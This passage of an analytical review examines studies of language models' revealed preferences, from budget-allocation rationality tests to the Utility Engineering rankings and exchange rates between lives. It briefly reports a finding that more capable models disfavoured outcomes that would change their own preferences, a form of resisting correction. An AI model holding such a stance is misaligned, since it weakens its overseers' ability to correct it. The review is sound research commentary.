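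The model divided points between two commodities in each of four domains. The pairs were two assets that paid out in different circumstances (risk), a reward today and one a month later (time), payments to the decision maker and to a stranger (social preferences), and meat and tomatoes (food). The model made 10,000 allocations, with 100 simulated subjects in each domain. The allocations revealed preferences only in the sense that the points bought something within the task, since nobody paid the model.

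| Domain | Subjects with no violation, of 100 | Average index, GPT-3.5 | Average index, people | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The violations were small. In the social domain, for instance, the 19 subjects who violated GARP must have had an average index of about 0.98, since the overall average was 0.997. Subjects were unlikely to pass the test by luck, because 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random from the same budgets violated GARP. GPT-3.5 scored significantly higher in all four domains than the human subjects, who came from a representative US sample of 347 that the researchers divided among three versions of the task. But GPT-3.5's 100 subjects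 were repeated runs of one model at temperature 0, so their uniformity is not comparable to agreement among 100 people.

The high scores depended on the wording. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the prices as "Y points = 1 unit", the model could afford the same bundles, but its average index fell in every domain. In the social domain, 88 of the 100 subjects scored below 0.9. The index also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 bundles. Both changes affected people too, but less.

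The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar wording may push the model towards the 50–50 splits common in text about dividing things, but this can't be the whole explanation. A buyer who always spends half her budget on each good satisfies GARP, because she maximizes the product of the two quantities. She also buys relatively less of a good as it gets more expensive, so the rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities is −1. The model's average correlations were between −0.95 and −0.99 with the original wording, but ranged from −0.50 to +0.27 with the new wording, so the model had largely stopped responding to prices in the usual way.

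Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 did not change the index, and neither did telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone elderly or college-educated. At temperature 1, however, the researchers excluded the 9.8% of replies that did not answer the question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a completeness index that would count such replies. The index is the probability that a model chooses an option from the menu it was given.

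### Two goods and simple rules

Passing GARP means that some utility function fits the purchases, and even very simple spending rules that ignore what the goods are pass this test. Besides the even split, a buyer can spend everything on the cheaper good, which maximizes the total number of units, or always buy equal quantities, which maximizes the smaller of the two quantities.

GPT-3.5's answers are close to what another such rule would produce. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices and got almost the same function in all four domains. The weight on the first commodity (on the higher payoff, in the risk tasks) was between 0.50 and 0.51, and the parameter for the curve's shape was between 0.47 and 0.52. If both were exactly 0.5, the model would be maximizing √a + √b, where a and b are the quantities of the two commodities. Such a buyer divides her points in proportion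 to the exchange rates. If a point buys three units of A or one of B, she spends 75 points on A and 25 on B.

GPT-3.5 could have followed this rule just by turning the numbers in the prompt into shares, though the estimates do not prove that it did. That might also partly explain why it did worse when the prompt no longer displayed those rates. The people in the experiment had different preferences in different domains, with a weight of 0.735 on their own payment against a stranger's and 0.583 on meat against tomatoes. The high scores are good evidence that GPT-3.5 handled one question format consistently, but much weaker evidence that it had preferences about risk, time, strangers or food.

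Using only two commodities also limits what the experiment could show about transitivity. Rose proved in 1958 that with two goods, any longer cycle of purchases already includes two purchases that contradict each other. The test therefore could not catch a model that was consistent on every pair of purchases but intransitive overall, which is possible with three goods. Chen and colleagues mention Rose's result.

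| Price of an apple, a banana and a cherry | She buys | She could have afforded instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | an apple | a banana |
| 3, 2, 1 | a banana | a cherry |
| 1, 3, 2 | a cherry | an apple |

No two of these purchases conflict. For instance, when she bought the banana, the apple cost 3 and she could not afford it. But the three purchases together form a cycle, because she chose the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry, and the cherry over the apple. Consistency in the risk domain also does not establish that a model maximizes expected utility, which requires independence as well.

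### Later models, roles and moral questions

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average indices between 0.994 and 1.000. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had averages between 0.953 and 0.994.

The two larger models did not score significantly differently when they chose from a list of 21 options instead of answering freely, although a similar change had made GPT-3.5 do worse. The smaller models scored lower with the list in both domains, and Llama's score for risk, for example, fell to 0.853. They usually scored even lower when one prompt contained all 25 budgets instead of presenting them one at a time, and Qwen's score for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739. The larger models therefore passed in formats that made the smaller ones inconsistent,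 but all four were tested with only two goods.

The evidence on role prompts conflicts. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist. Wen reports an average index of 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist, compared with 0.916 for an agent with no speciality, and concludes that specialization makes models less rational. But the agent with no speciality also had 99 GARP violations in its 100 sets of budgets, more than the biotechnology expert's 88, so the specialist roles can't explain why violations were so common. Wen also says Chen and colleagues found an average index of 0.873 for GPT, but the lowest average they reported under their standard wording was 0.997.

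Wang and colleagues found that roles had no significant effect on how consistent the models' purchases were in any of 112 comparisons. The comparisons covered four models, and the roles varied by occupation, age, gender, education and ethnicity. The same roles did change how the models played economic games, such as dividing money with another player. The larger and better-controlled experiment suggests that a role can change what a model chooses without making its purchases less consistent.

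In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) replaced goods with answers to moral questions. The study asked 39 models to rate, from 0 to 5, how much they agreed with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 sets of answers that satisfied the same linear constraint. This constraint worked like a budget because it tied each answer to the others. Since a respondent may prefer to agree less with a statement, the method also allows negative prices.

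The models did not satisfy GARP. Seror argues that even a consistent model might fail, because the 100 randomly drawn options may not include the one it would have chosen. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated random choices from the same menus. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have reached that level, so some of the seven were probably following a pattern. The test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choice at that level.

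For the seven models that passed, the estimated ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral midpoint of 2.5. A model that always picked the set of answers nearest the middle of the scale would do well on this test without having any moral view.

### Violations as a training signal

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using violations to train models as well as to evaluate them, because a researcher can check purchases against one another without deciding what a model ought to buy. A developer would generate budgets, have the model spend them, and add a penalty equal to 1 minus the efficiency index. The buyer who chose (4,1) and then (1,4) would get a penalty of one third.

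The developer would keep the model in one role within each batch, since a grocery shopper and a pension manager need not have the same preferences. If the same budget were described in several ways, changes in choices like GPT-3.5's between two price wordings would count as violations. Andrews also recommends richer tests than two goods and a few budgets, since collecting data from language models costs little. Andrews gives proofs for the proposal but does not train a model.

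One of the proofs deals with a flaw in the index, which can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a buyer takes (2,0) when both prices are 1, so (0,2) would have cost the same. At prices 1 and 2 she takes (0,2), although (2,0) would have cost half as much. This violates GARP, but the first comparison disappears for any e below 1, so the index is 1 and the penalty is zero. Andrews shows that such ties have probability zero if the developer draws prices independently from a continuous range, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that round. The last condition rules out putting all the rounds in one conversation, as Wang and colleagues did in their main experiment.

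Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that the penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its strength. They also cite evidence that the efficiency index is very sensitive to how researchers design the measurement. They instead train on examples of consistent behaviour. They generated 50,000 artificial buyers who satisfied GARP over 50 budgets with three goods, and used them to fine-tune Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series and is not a language model. They then had it predict the choices of 154 people in an earlier experiment, only 20 of whom satisfied GARP.

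Fine-tuning reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five, ten or fifteen. The improvement can't be credited to GARP specifically, because Aguiar and Kashaev did not compare it with the effect of fine-tuning on artificial buyers who violated GARP. The artificial buyers they used always spent exactly 100, as the people also had to, so the model may have gained much of its accuracy from learning how prices limit quantities. The experiment measured how well the model predicted people's purchases and did not test whether its own choices became more consistent.

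If a developer trained a language model with Andrews's penalty, the model's score on similar budgets would mainly show that the training had worked. The penalty would be the obvious explanation for any consistency, whereas the cause is less clear in a model that nobody trained to be consistent. The model could also reduce the penalty to zero by splitting every budget evenly, whatever the goods were. Afriat's theorem would still apply, so a utility function would fit the purchases, but Andrews stresses that this function could be a terrible one, since the penalty favors no objective over another.

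Tests that differ from the training would be more informative. A developer could fit a utility function to the trained model's purchases, then ask the model to choose directly between two bundles that had never appeared in the same budget. The model could not answer such questions by applying the even-split rule. If its answers matched the fitted function, the training would have produced a ranking that the model also used outside budget problems, though that may not amount to having a utility function.

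## Five hundred outcomes ranked: the Utility Engineering study

Following one ranking across hundreds of unrelated questions would be better evidence that a model has a utility function than spending consistently on two goods. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such a ranking by asking models about 500 possible outcomes, and concluded that large language models have developed "value systems". The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released the study in February 2025 and presented a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

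Some outcomes concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak, $10 or a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are public events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The paper reports 18 open models and five proprietary ones, although its appendix lists 28 open models. The proprietary models, all since replaced by newer ones, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

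### From answers to utilities

Asking about all 124,750 pairs, with ten answers in each order, would have taken about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 pairs, or 7% of them, and used the early answers to choose the later questions. They first had the model compare each outcome with two others picked at random, and fitted a provisional set of utilities. They then added up to 500 pairs at a time, favouring outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons and pairs whose utilities were close. The researchers would learn almost nothing from asking about $500,000 and an asteroid, because they can already predict the answer. With the same number of questions, this method gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

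The utilities come from a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. For every answer, the model draws a new utility for each of the two outcomes and picks the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

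Suppose the fit gives these values:

| Outcome | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Kayak | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Parrot | −0.6 | 0.6 |

For the horse and the kayak, the difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the predicted probability of choosing the horse is Φ(0.8), or 79%. The probability of choosing the kayak over the parrot is also 79%. For the horse over the parrot, it is Φ(1.6/0.85), or 97%. The formula gives this last prediction even if nobody has asked about that pair.

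In a Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher mean utility always wins more than half the time, so the model satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. It is also a mixture of rankings, because each set of drawn utilities puts the outcomes in some order. But it can violate strong stochastic transitivity when some outcomes have much more variable utilities than others. If A has mean 2 and standard deviation 3, while B and C have means 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, B beats C almost every time but A beats C only 75% of the time.

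Fitting means adjusting 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, to bring the predicted choice probabilities as close as possible to the observed ones. A close fit isn't guaranteed, because there are 8,965 observed probabilities to match. The researchers then checked the fitted utilities on pairs they had left out of the fitting.

### How well one ranking fits

The revised version of the study compares GPT-4o with a simulated model that answers "A" or "B" at random. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical chooser to help interpret the other two.

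| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers | Six-tier chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 93% |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities | 92.0% | 50.3% | 92% |
| Cyclic triples | 2.5% | 33% | under 1% |

Confidence is the share of a pair's 20 answers that favour the outcome chosen more often. Random answers score above 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model usually chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. Mazeika and colleagues report cycle rates as base-10 logarithms (−1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for random answers), which the table gives as percentages.

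"Utility Engineering" also reports that cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. GPT-4o was among the most capable models in the study, but its rate was 2.5%, so this did not hold for all of them. The 33% rate for random answers is also higher than the 25% that coin flips produce when every pair has a winner, possibly because some ties counted towards cycles. Neither discrepancy changes the main result, which is that GPT-4o produced about a thirteenth as many cycles as random answers did and a single ranking predicted most of its choices.

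That ranking could be much coarser than a list of 500 places. A chooser could sort the outcomes into six equal tiers, from disasters to great benefits, then always pick the outcome in the higher tier and flip a coin when both are in the same tier. Two random outcomes come from different tiers about five times in six, so fitted utilities would predict 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/6, or 92%, of its usual choices. A cycle would need three outcomes from the same tier, which happens in about one triple in 36, so fewer than 1% of triples would be cyclic. Six numbers could describe all of this chooser's preferences, yet it would do as well as GPT-4o or better on all three measures.

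GPT-4o does make some finer distinctions, such as between a car and different sums of money. But the held-out pairs were a random sample, so many of them must have been easy, and the averages don't show how common the finer distinctions are.

The same problem affects the cycle rate. Take three outcomes with equally spaced mean utilities, and let the square root in Thurstone's formula be 1 for each pair. Single answers to the three questions will form a cycle 22% of the time if neighbours are 0.25 apart, but only 0.05% of the time if they are 2 apart. A list that includes asteroids, parrots and cuts in world poverty contains many widely spaced triples, which would hardly ever cycle even if the model were quite erratic about similar outcomes.

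Mazeika and colleagues state only that they sampled the triples at random from the "preference graph", the network of compared outcomes. If they used the pairs their selection method favoured, many of the triples contained outcomes with similar utilities, and the low cycle rate is impressive. If they drew from all 500 outcomes, most of the triples were easy to rank consistently. A separate cycle rate for outcomes with similar fitted utilities would show which interpretation is right.

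### Lotteries, open questions and activations

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, looked more like utility maximisers on every measure. Mazeika and colleagues use MMLU scores to measure what they call scale.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 |
| Cycles (logarithm of the rate) | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities | 0.76 |
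| Error in valuing lotteries with stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing lotteries with unstated probabilities | −0.68 |
| Error in valuing means to an end | −0.56 |
| Open questions answered with the highest-utility option | 0.87 |

Some of this improvement may have little to do with preferences. A model has to match an option to a letter to answer both MMLU questions and forced choices. A small model that often confuses the letters would get a low MMLU score and also seem to have unstable preferences.

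For the lottery test, the researchers added options such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. If $100 had a utility of 0.4 and $0 a utility of −0.6, the lottery's expected utility would be −0.1. The average difference between the two was smaller for more capable models. This was also true when the model had to judge the probabilities for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

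This result could have come out differently, because the Thurstonian fit measures distances between utilities by how reliably a model chooses, whereas expected utility theory measures them by the risks an agent will take. These measures can differ, since someone might always choose $1,000 over $900 but take hardly any risk to get the extra $100. Agreement would therefore be new information about a model. But noisy answers make the fitted utilities of weaker models less precise, which alone would increase their errors. And a model with a small average error can still violate independence in particular choices.

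Another experiment used 20 short scenarios to test whether models value some outcomes as means to others. In one, Bob can work hard for a promotion, with a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out. If he doesn't work for it, the chances are 20% and 80%. If a model values hard work only for its results, its utility for Bob's working hard should follow from its utilities for the promotion and the burnout. More capable models had utilities that fit this pattern more closely. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, the utilities fit much less closely, and the fit no longer improved with capability.

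Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of options per question, so the rate expected by chance is unknown. The result shows that the ranking extends beyond answers of "A" or "B", but not necessarily that the model pursues what it ranks highest, because a model that named the most famous painting in both formats would score 100%.

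Finally, the researchers looked for utilities inside the open models. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights adjusted to predict something about the text. The researchers used probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it processed that outcome alone. In small models, the predicted utilities identified the model's choices little better than chance. In larger models, they were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the answers.

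Because the model saw only one outcome at a time, the probes suggest that large models represent something like a score for an outcome before they compare it with another. They do not establish that the model uses this score to choose. A probe could instead rely on information the activations contain about whether a text describes something pleasant or terrible. To test whether the model uses the score, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether its choices changed as the probe predicted.

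### Exchange rates between lives

In the study's most widely discussed result, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues stress that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked directly, and that the exchange rates appear only in the overall pattern of its choices.

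The calculation starts with outcomes that describe different quantities of each good, such as 10 or 100 lives in a given country. The researchers fit a utility to each of these outcomes in the usual way, and then fit a curve for each good X,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity. They exclude a good if its curve fits badly. The exchange rate between two goods comes from finding the quantities at which their utilities are equal. If both curves have the same slope a, one unit of X is worth

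e^((b_X − b_Y)/a)

units of Y. With a slope of 0.5 and a difference of 1.15 between the two values of b, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10.

Because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent, a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can have an extreme exchange rate. Suppose the slope is 0.1, the difference in b is 0.2, and the square root in Thurstone's formula is again 1. When the numbers of lives are equal, the model chooses country X over country Y only 58% of the time. Multiplying the number of lives by ten has about the same effect, since it raises the utility by 0.23. Yet the formula gives a rate of e², so one life in X appears to be worth more than seven in Y. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that nationality strongly affects a model's choices, or that nationality affects them only slightly and the number of lives hardly affects them at all. The slopes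 would distinguish these two cases.

The wording is also ambiguous because the prompt presents each option as an observation. In the revised version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model may compare the options with its own picture of the world. A model whose picture already includes a cure for cancer, for example, may assign little value to the observation that cancer has been cured. Likewise, news that some people in a country have survived might suggest something about conditions there, so a model could prefer one piece of news to another without valuing the people differently. A later repeat of the measurement, published online, produced widely different rates for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", although both phrases refer to the same people, so at least some of the rates depend on the description.

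In an online discussion of the original paper, Mazeika wrote that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and that the team would soon add this result to the paper. He suggested thinking of the rates without reasoning as quick, intuitive values and the rates with reasoning as more deliberate ones. The NeurIPS version adds a comparison with random answers and a section on limitations, but not the reasoning result. Without the design and the numbers, readers cannot tell how large the effect was or which models showed it.

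If the effect is real, the published exchange rates describe only how models answer when they have to reply with one letter, and many current models reason before they answer. The reasoned answers would not necessarily be the model's true preferences, because a model might recognise a question about fairness while reasoning and give the answer its developer trained it to give. But a claim about what GPT-4o values would have to specify whether it refers to the one-letter answers or the reasoned ones.

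### Indifference, gaps and position bias

Describing a model's preferences with a utility function also requires assuming that they are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign of "emerging completeness", reasoning that larger models are less often indifferent and give steadier answers when the researchers vary the question. But the paper's definition of completeness allows indifference. An agent that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences, even though its average confidence would be no higher than that of coin flips.

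Confidence can also be high when completeness fails. An agent with a preferential gap between two outcomes still has to name one, and if it always named the one that comes first in the alphabet, it would score 100% on that pair. Mazeika and colleagues note that a gap would appear as a missing link in the preference graph, but in their experiment a link is missing only when they did not ask about the pair. Average confidence therefore measures decisiveness, and the experiment does not test completeness.

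The treatment of position bias raises a related problem. When a model answers "A" in both orders of a pair, averaging over the orders makes the Thurstonian fit give the two outcomes about the same mean, as if the model were indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues believe the model is indifferent in such cases. They point out that averaging improves accuracy and that strong order effects become rarer as models become more capable. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The revised version of the paper adds that only the accuracy of the utilities after averaging matters.

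If a model always answered "A", averaging over both orders would give it a confidence of 50% on every pair, and no ranking would predict its choices. Position bias alone therefore can't explain GPT-4o's high accuracy. But that accuracy doesn't show that position bias expresses indifference, since averaging would also help to remove the bias if it were only an artefact.

The researchers could use the answers they already have to test whether order effects reflect indifference. If so, the effects should be common between outcomes with nearly equal fitted utilities and rare between those with very different utilities. They should also be transitive. If a model always answers "A" when comparing a car with $3,000, and again when comparing $3,000 with a boat, it should do the same for the car and the boat. Preferential gaps need not follow this rule. Improving one option step by step would distinguish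 gaps from indifference more directly.

### From a ranking to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues respond to some doubts about the term "value system" by explaining that they use a utility function to represent whatever an agent values. This doesn't imply a utilitarian morality, and the claim that a model has a utility function can be refuted by showing that no consistent ranking fits its answers. The researchers accept that utilities are an awkward way to express moral rules that forbid an act whatever its benefits. The study gives good evidence that the more capable models have value systems in this limited sense, at least coarse ones.

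The paper also makes larger claims, including that AI systems are acquiring goals of their own. A simpler explanation of the ranking is that capable models know which outcomes people generally consider better. Such knowledge would improve with capability, and researchers could find it in a model's activations. It would also explain why the utilities of different models became more alike as their MMLU scores rose, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. They reply that utilities have far more structure than ordinary biases and can guide what a model does. But common knowledge about what is good and bad also has a lot of structure, so structure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

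Preferences that most people would reject are better evidence against the simpler explanation that models reflect common opinion. Besides the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models were more opposed to outcomes that would change their own preferences, with a correlation of −0.64 between MMLU score and acceptance of such changes. They caution that this does not mean today's models resist modification. They also report that more capable models disliked outcomes giving an AI coercive power, which most people would find reassuring, and that GPT-4o discounted future money along the same kind of curve as people do. On 150 proposals for US policy, most of the models clustered together in a position the researchers consider left-leaning. These results are mixed, and the exchange rates, which seem hardest to explain as common opinion, reportedly shrink when models reason.

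Mazeika and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation, wording and labels, and placing the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated with the originals. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one prompt, though later researchers who tested it in other contexts found less uniform results.

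A single sentence assigning a role had a much larger effect. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The ranking it gives without an assigned role may belong to the assistant character its developer trained it to play. That character could still matter a great deal in practice, since it is the one most users meet.

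Training can also replace a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate groups of six US citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and had each group vote on pairs of outcomes. They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 of these questions. Its agreement with the majority vote on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, the share of open questions it answered with its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues describe this tendency as mostly preserved. In a model of this size, most answers to open questions did not follow the fitted utilities before or after training, so changing its forced choices gave limited control over those answers.

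## Improving one option step by step

Most pairs of outcomes drawn at random are easy to rank, so a model can look consistent on them without making fine distinctions. A more demanding test improves one outcome step by step and compares each version with the same alternative. Suppose a model prefers A, ten minutes of human happiness, to an unrelated outcome B, and prefers A⁺, ten minutes of stronger happiness, to A. By transitivity, it should then prefer A⁺ to B. If it prefers B instead, its preferences form the cycle A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A⁺. The small-improvement test uses the same three options but starts with an agent that has no preference between A and B.

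In *Incoherent Values?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT Lab), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran this test on ten language models. They conclude that models have less coherent values than Mazeika and colleagues had claimed, and that coherence does not increase with model size.

### Building the ladders

The researchers chose outcomes from the Utility Engineering study and added three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step "value ladder" with the original at step 4. An online presentation of their study, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, gives the happiness ladder as an example. At step 1 a person feels a faint flicker of contentment, at step 4 she is simply happy, and at step 7 she is happier than she has ever been. Each feeling lasts ten minutes.

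Ajayi and colleagues left out yes-or-no events, such as abolishing the US Electoral College, and outcomes with no obvious better direction, such as a 20% rise in the number of Hindus. They also left out outcomes that differ only in amount, such as receiving $10 or $500, although sums of money would have made very clean ladders. The ladders they used mostly rely on descriptions of intensity written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision.

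The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 audit 146 ladders. To keep its place, a ladder had to pass three tests:

- GPT-5.5 had to pick the better step in at least 95% of 42 comparisons, which covered all 21 pairs in both orders.
- It had to put the seven shuffled steps in exactly the intended order.
- It judged ten times whether each step up changed only the intended property. A ladder failed if at least four of its six steps up were clearly suspect.

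The last test was lenient because the researchers kept the 115 ladders with inconclusive results. Only nine ladders passed outright, and 22 failed. One hundred ladders remained after all three tests, including 29 about US politics, 15 about personal finances and one about religion.

### Curves that rise and fall

The models compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 outcomes from the original study. Each pair appeared ten times in each order at temperature 0, which gives 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model configuration. The win rate is the share of answers that favour the ladder outcome. The seven win rates for one ladder against one of the 30 outcomes form a curve, so each configuration produced 3,000 curves. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next.

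Six of the ten models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered, which makes 16 configurations.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
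| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared each step with a fixed alternative, only 59.5% of their preference curves rose or stayed level at every step. Ajayi and colleagues say a coherent model would score close to 100%.

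Less strict measures gave much better results, showing that the models responded to the steps, mostly in the right direction. When the researchers fitted each curve with the closest curve that only rises or only falls, the fit explained 93% of the variation on average. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether choices of the ladder outcome become more frequent as the steps improve, showed a significant upward trend in 77.2% of the curves. The researchers also predicted held-out answers from the step number and the identity of the alternative. Given one answer that favoured the ladder outcome and one that did not, the predictions distinguished them 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the step numbers were shuffled.

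Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, by 33 percentage points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the full-size model. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full-size model without it. Other models gained little, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning. The GPT-5.4 gains are uncertain because the researchers capped these models' output at 150 or 200 tokens when reasoning was on, while the other reasoning models could use 3,000. If the cap covered the reasoning itself, the models would have run out of tokens before answering the comparisons they reasoned about longest. The researchers discarded replies they could not parse, so the scores may leave out some of the hardest comparisons.

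Size made no consistent difference. Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B scored about as high as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this. Their evidence on size is limited because six of the 16 configurations come from one family, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared more than 20 models.

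### When a fall is a cycle

MINT Lab's presentation treats any fall in the win rate as a cycle, but a cycle requires the win rate to fall from above one half to below it, so that the model favours A over B but B over the improved A⁺. Some invented curves show the difference.

| Win rates from step 1 to step 7 | Never falls | Contains a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | yes | no |
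| 0.80, 0.85, 0.95, 0.90, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | no | no |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | no | yes |
| 0.50 at every step | yes | no |

In the second curve, the model favours the ladder outcome at every step, and one changed answer out of 20 could explain the fall. The paper's example of a failure is a fall from 0.50 to 0.48. At 0.50 the model has no preference between A and B, so there is no strict cycle, and 20 answers are too few to distinguish the two rates.

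A curve also has six chances to fail. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a fall, about 61% of curves would pass, because 0.92⁶ is about 0.61. The average score of 59.5% is therefore compatible with models getting about 11 in 12 steps right.

Ajayi and colleagues define more suitable measures in an appendix. They propose counting only falls between win rates whose confidence intervals don't overlap, checking whether win rates reliably cross one half, and using simulations to estimate whether chance could explain a fall. But the paper reports no results for these measures, so we can't tell how many of the failed curves contain a cycle.

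### How much the test demands

Weak stochastic transitivity only forbids the curve from falling across one half, so strict monotonicity is closer to strong stochastic transitivity. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) cites a 1969 proof by Tversky and Edward Russo that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives. For pairwise choices, this means that if one option is chosen over some comparison option at least as often as another is, the same holds for every comparison option. The comparison option can be A itself. A⁺ is chosen over A more than half the time, whereas A would be chosen over an exact copy of itself half the time. So A⁺ must be chosen over any B at least as often as A is, and the curve can't fall.

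People often violate the strong condition. Rieskamp and colleagues cite two experiments with gambles in which about a quarter of triples violated it. In another experiment they cite, people chose which celebrity to talk to for an hour, and 46% of triples violated it.

However, a ladder avoids one common cause of these violations. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells Leonard Savage's story of a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child immediately picks a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but still hesitates between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. Strict monotonicity requires only that adding the bell not make the child less likely to choose the bicycle.

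That is a reasonable demand, and milder theories of noisy choice make it too. He and Natenzon study moderate stochastic transitivity, under which P(A⁺B) must be greater than the smaller of P(A⁺A) and P(AB), unless all three are equal, whenever the last two are at least one half. If A⁺ almost always beats A, this already rules out a fall in that range. For a mixture of rankings, the inequality from Tversky's gambles becomes

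P(A⁺B) ≥ P(AB) − (1 − P(A⁺A)).

If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings and it picks A⁺ over A 97.3% of the time, the true fall can therefore be at most 2.7 percentage points. A large, well-measured fall would be evidence against such a mixture, even if the choice rate stayed on the same side of 50%. But a test of strict monotonicity also counts small or badly measured falls as violations.

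### The base model's low score

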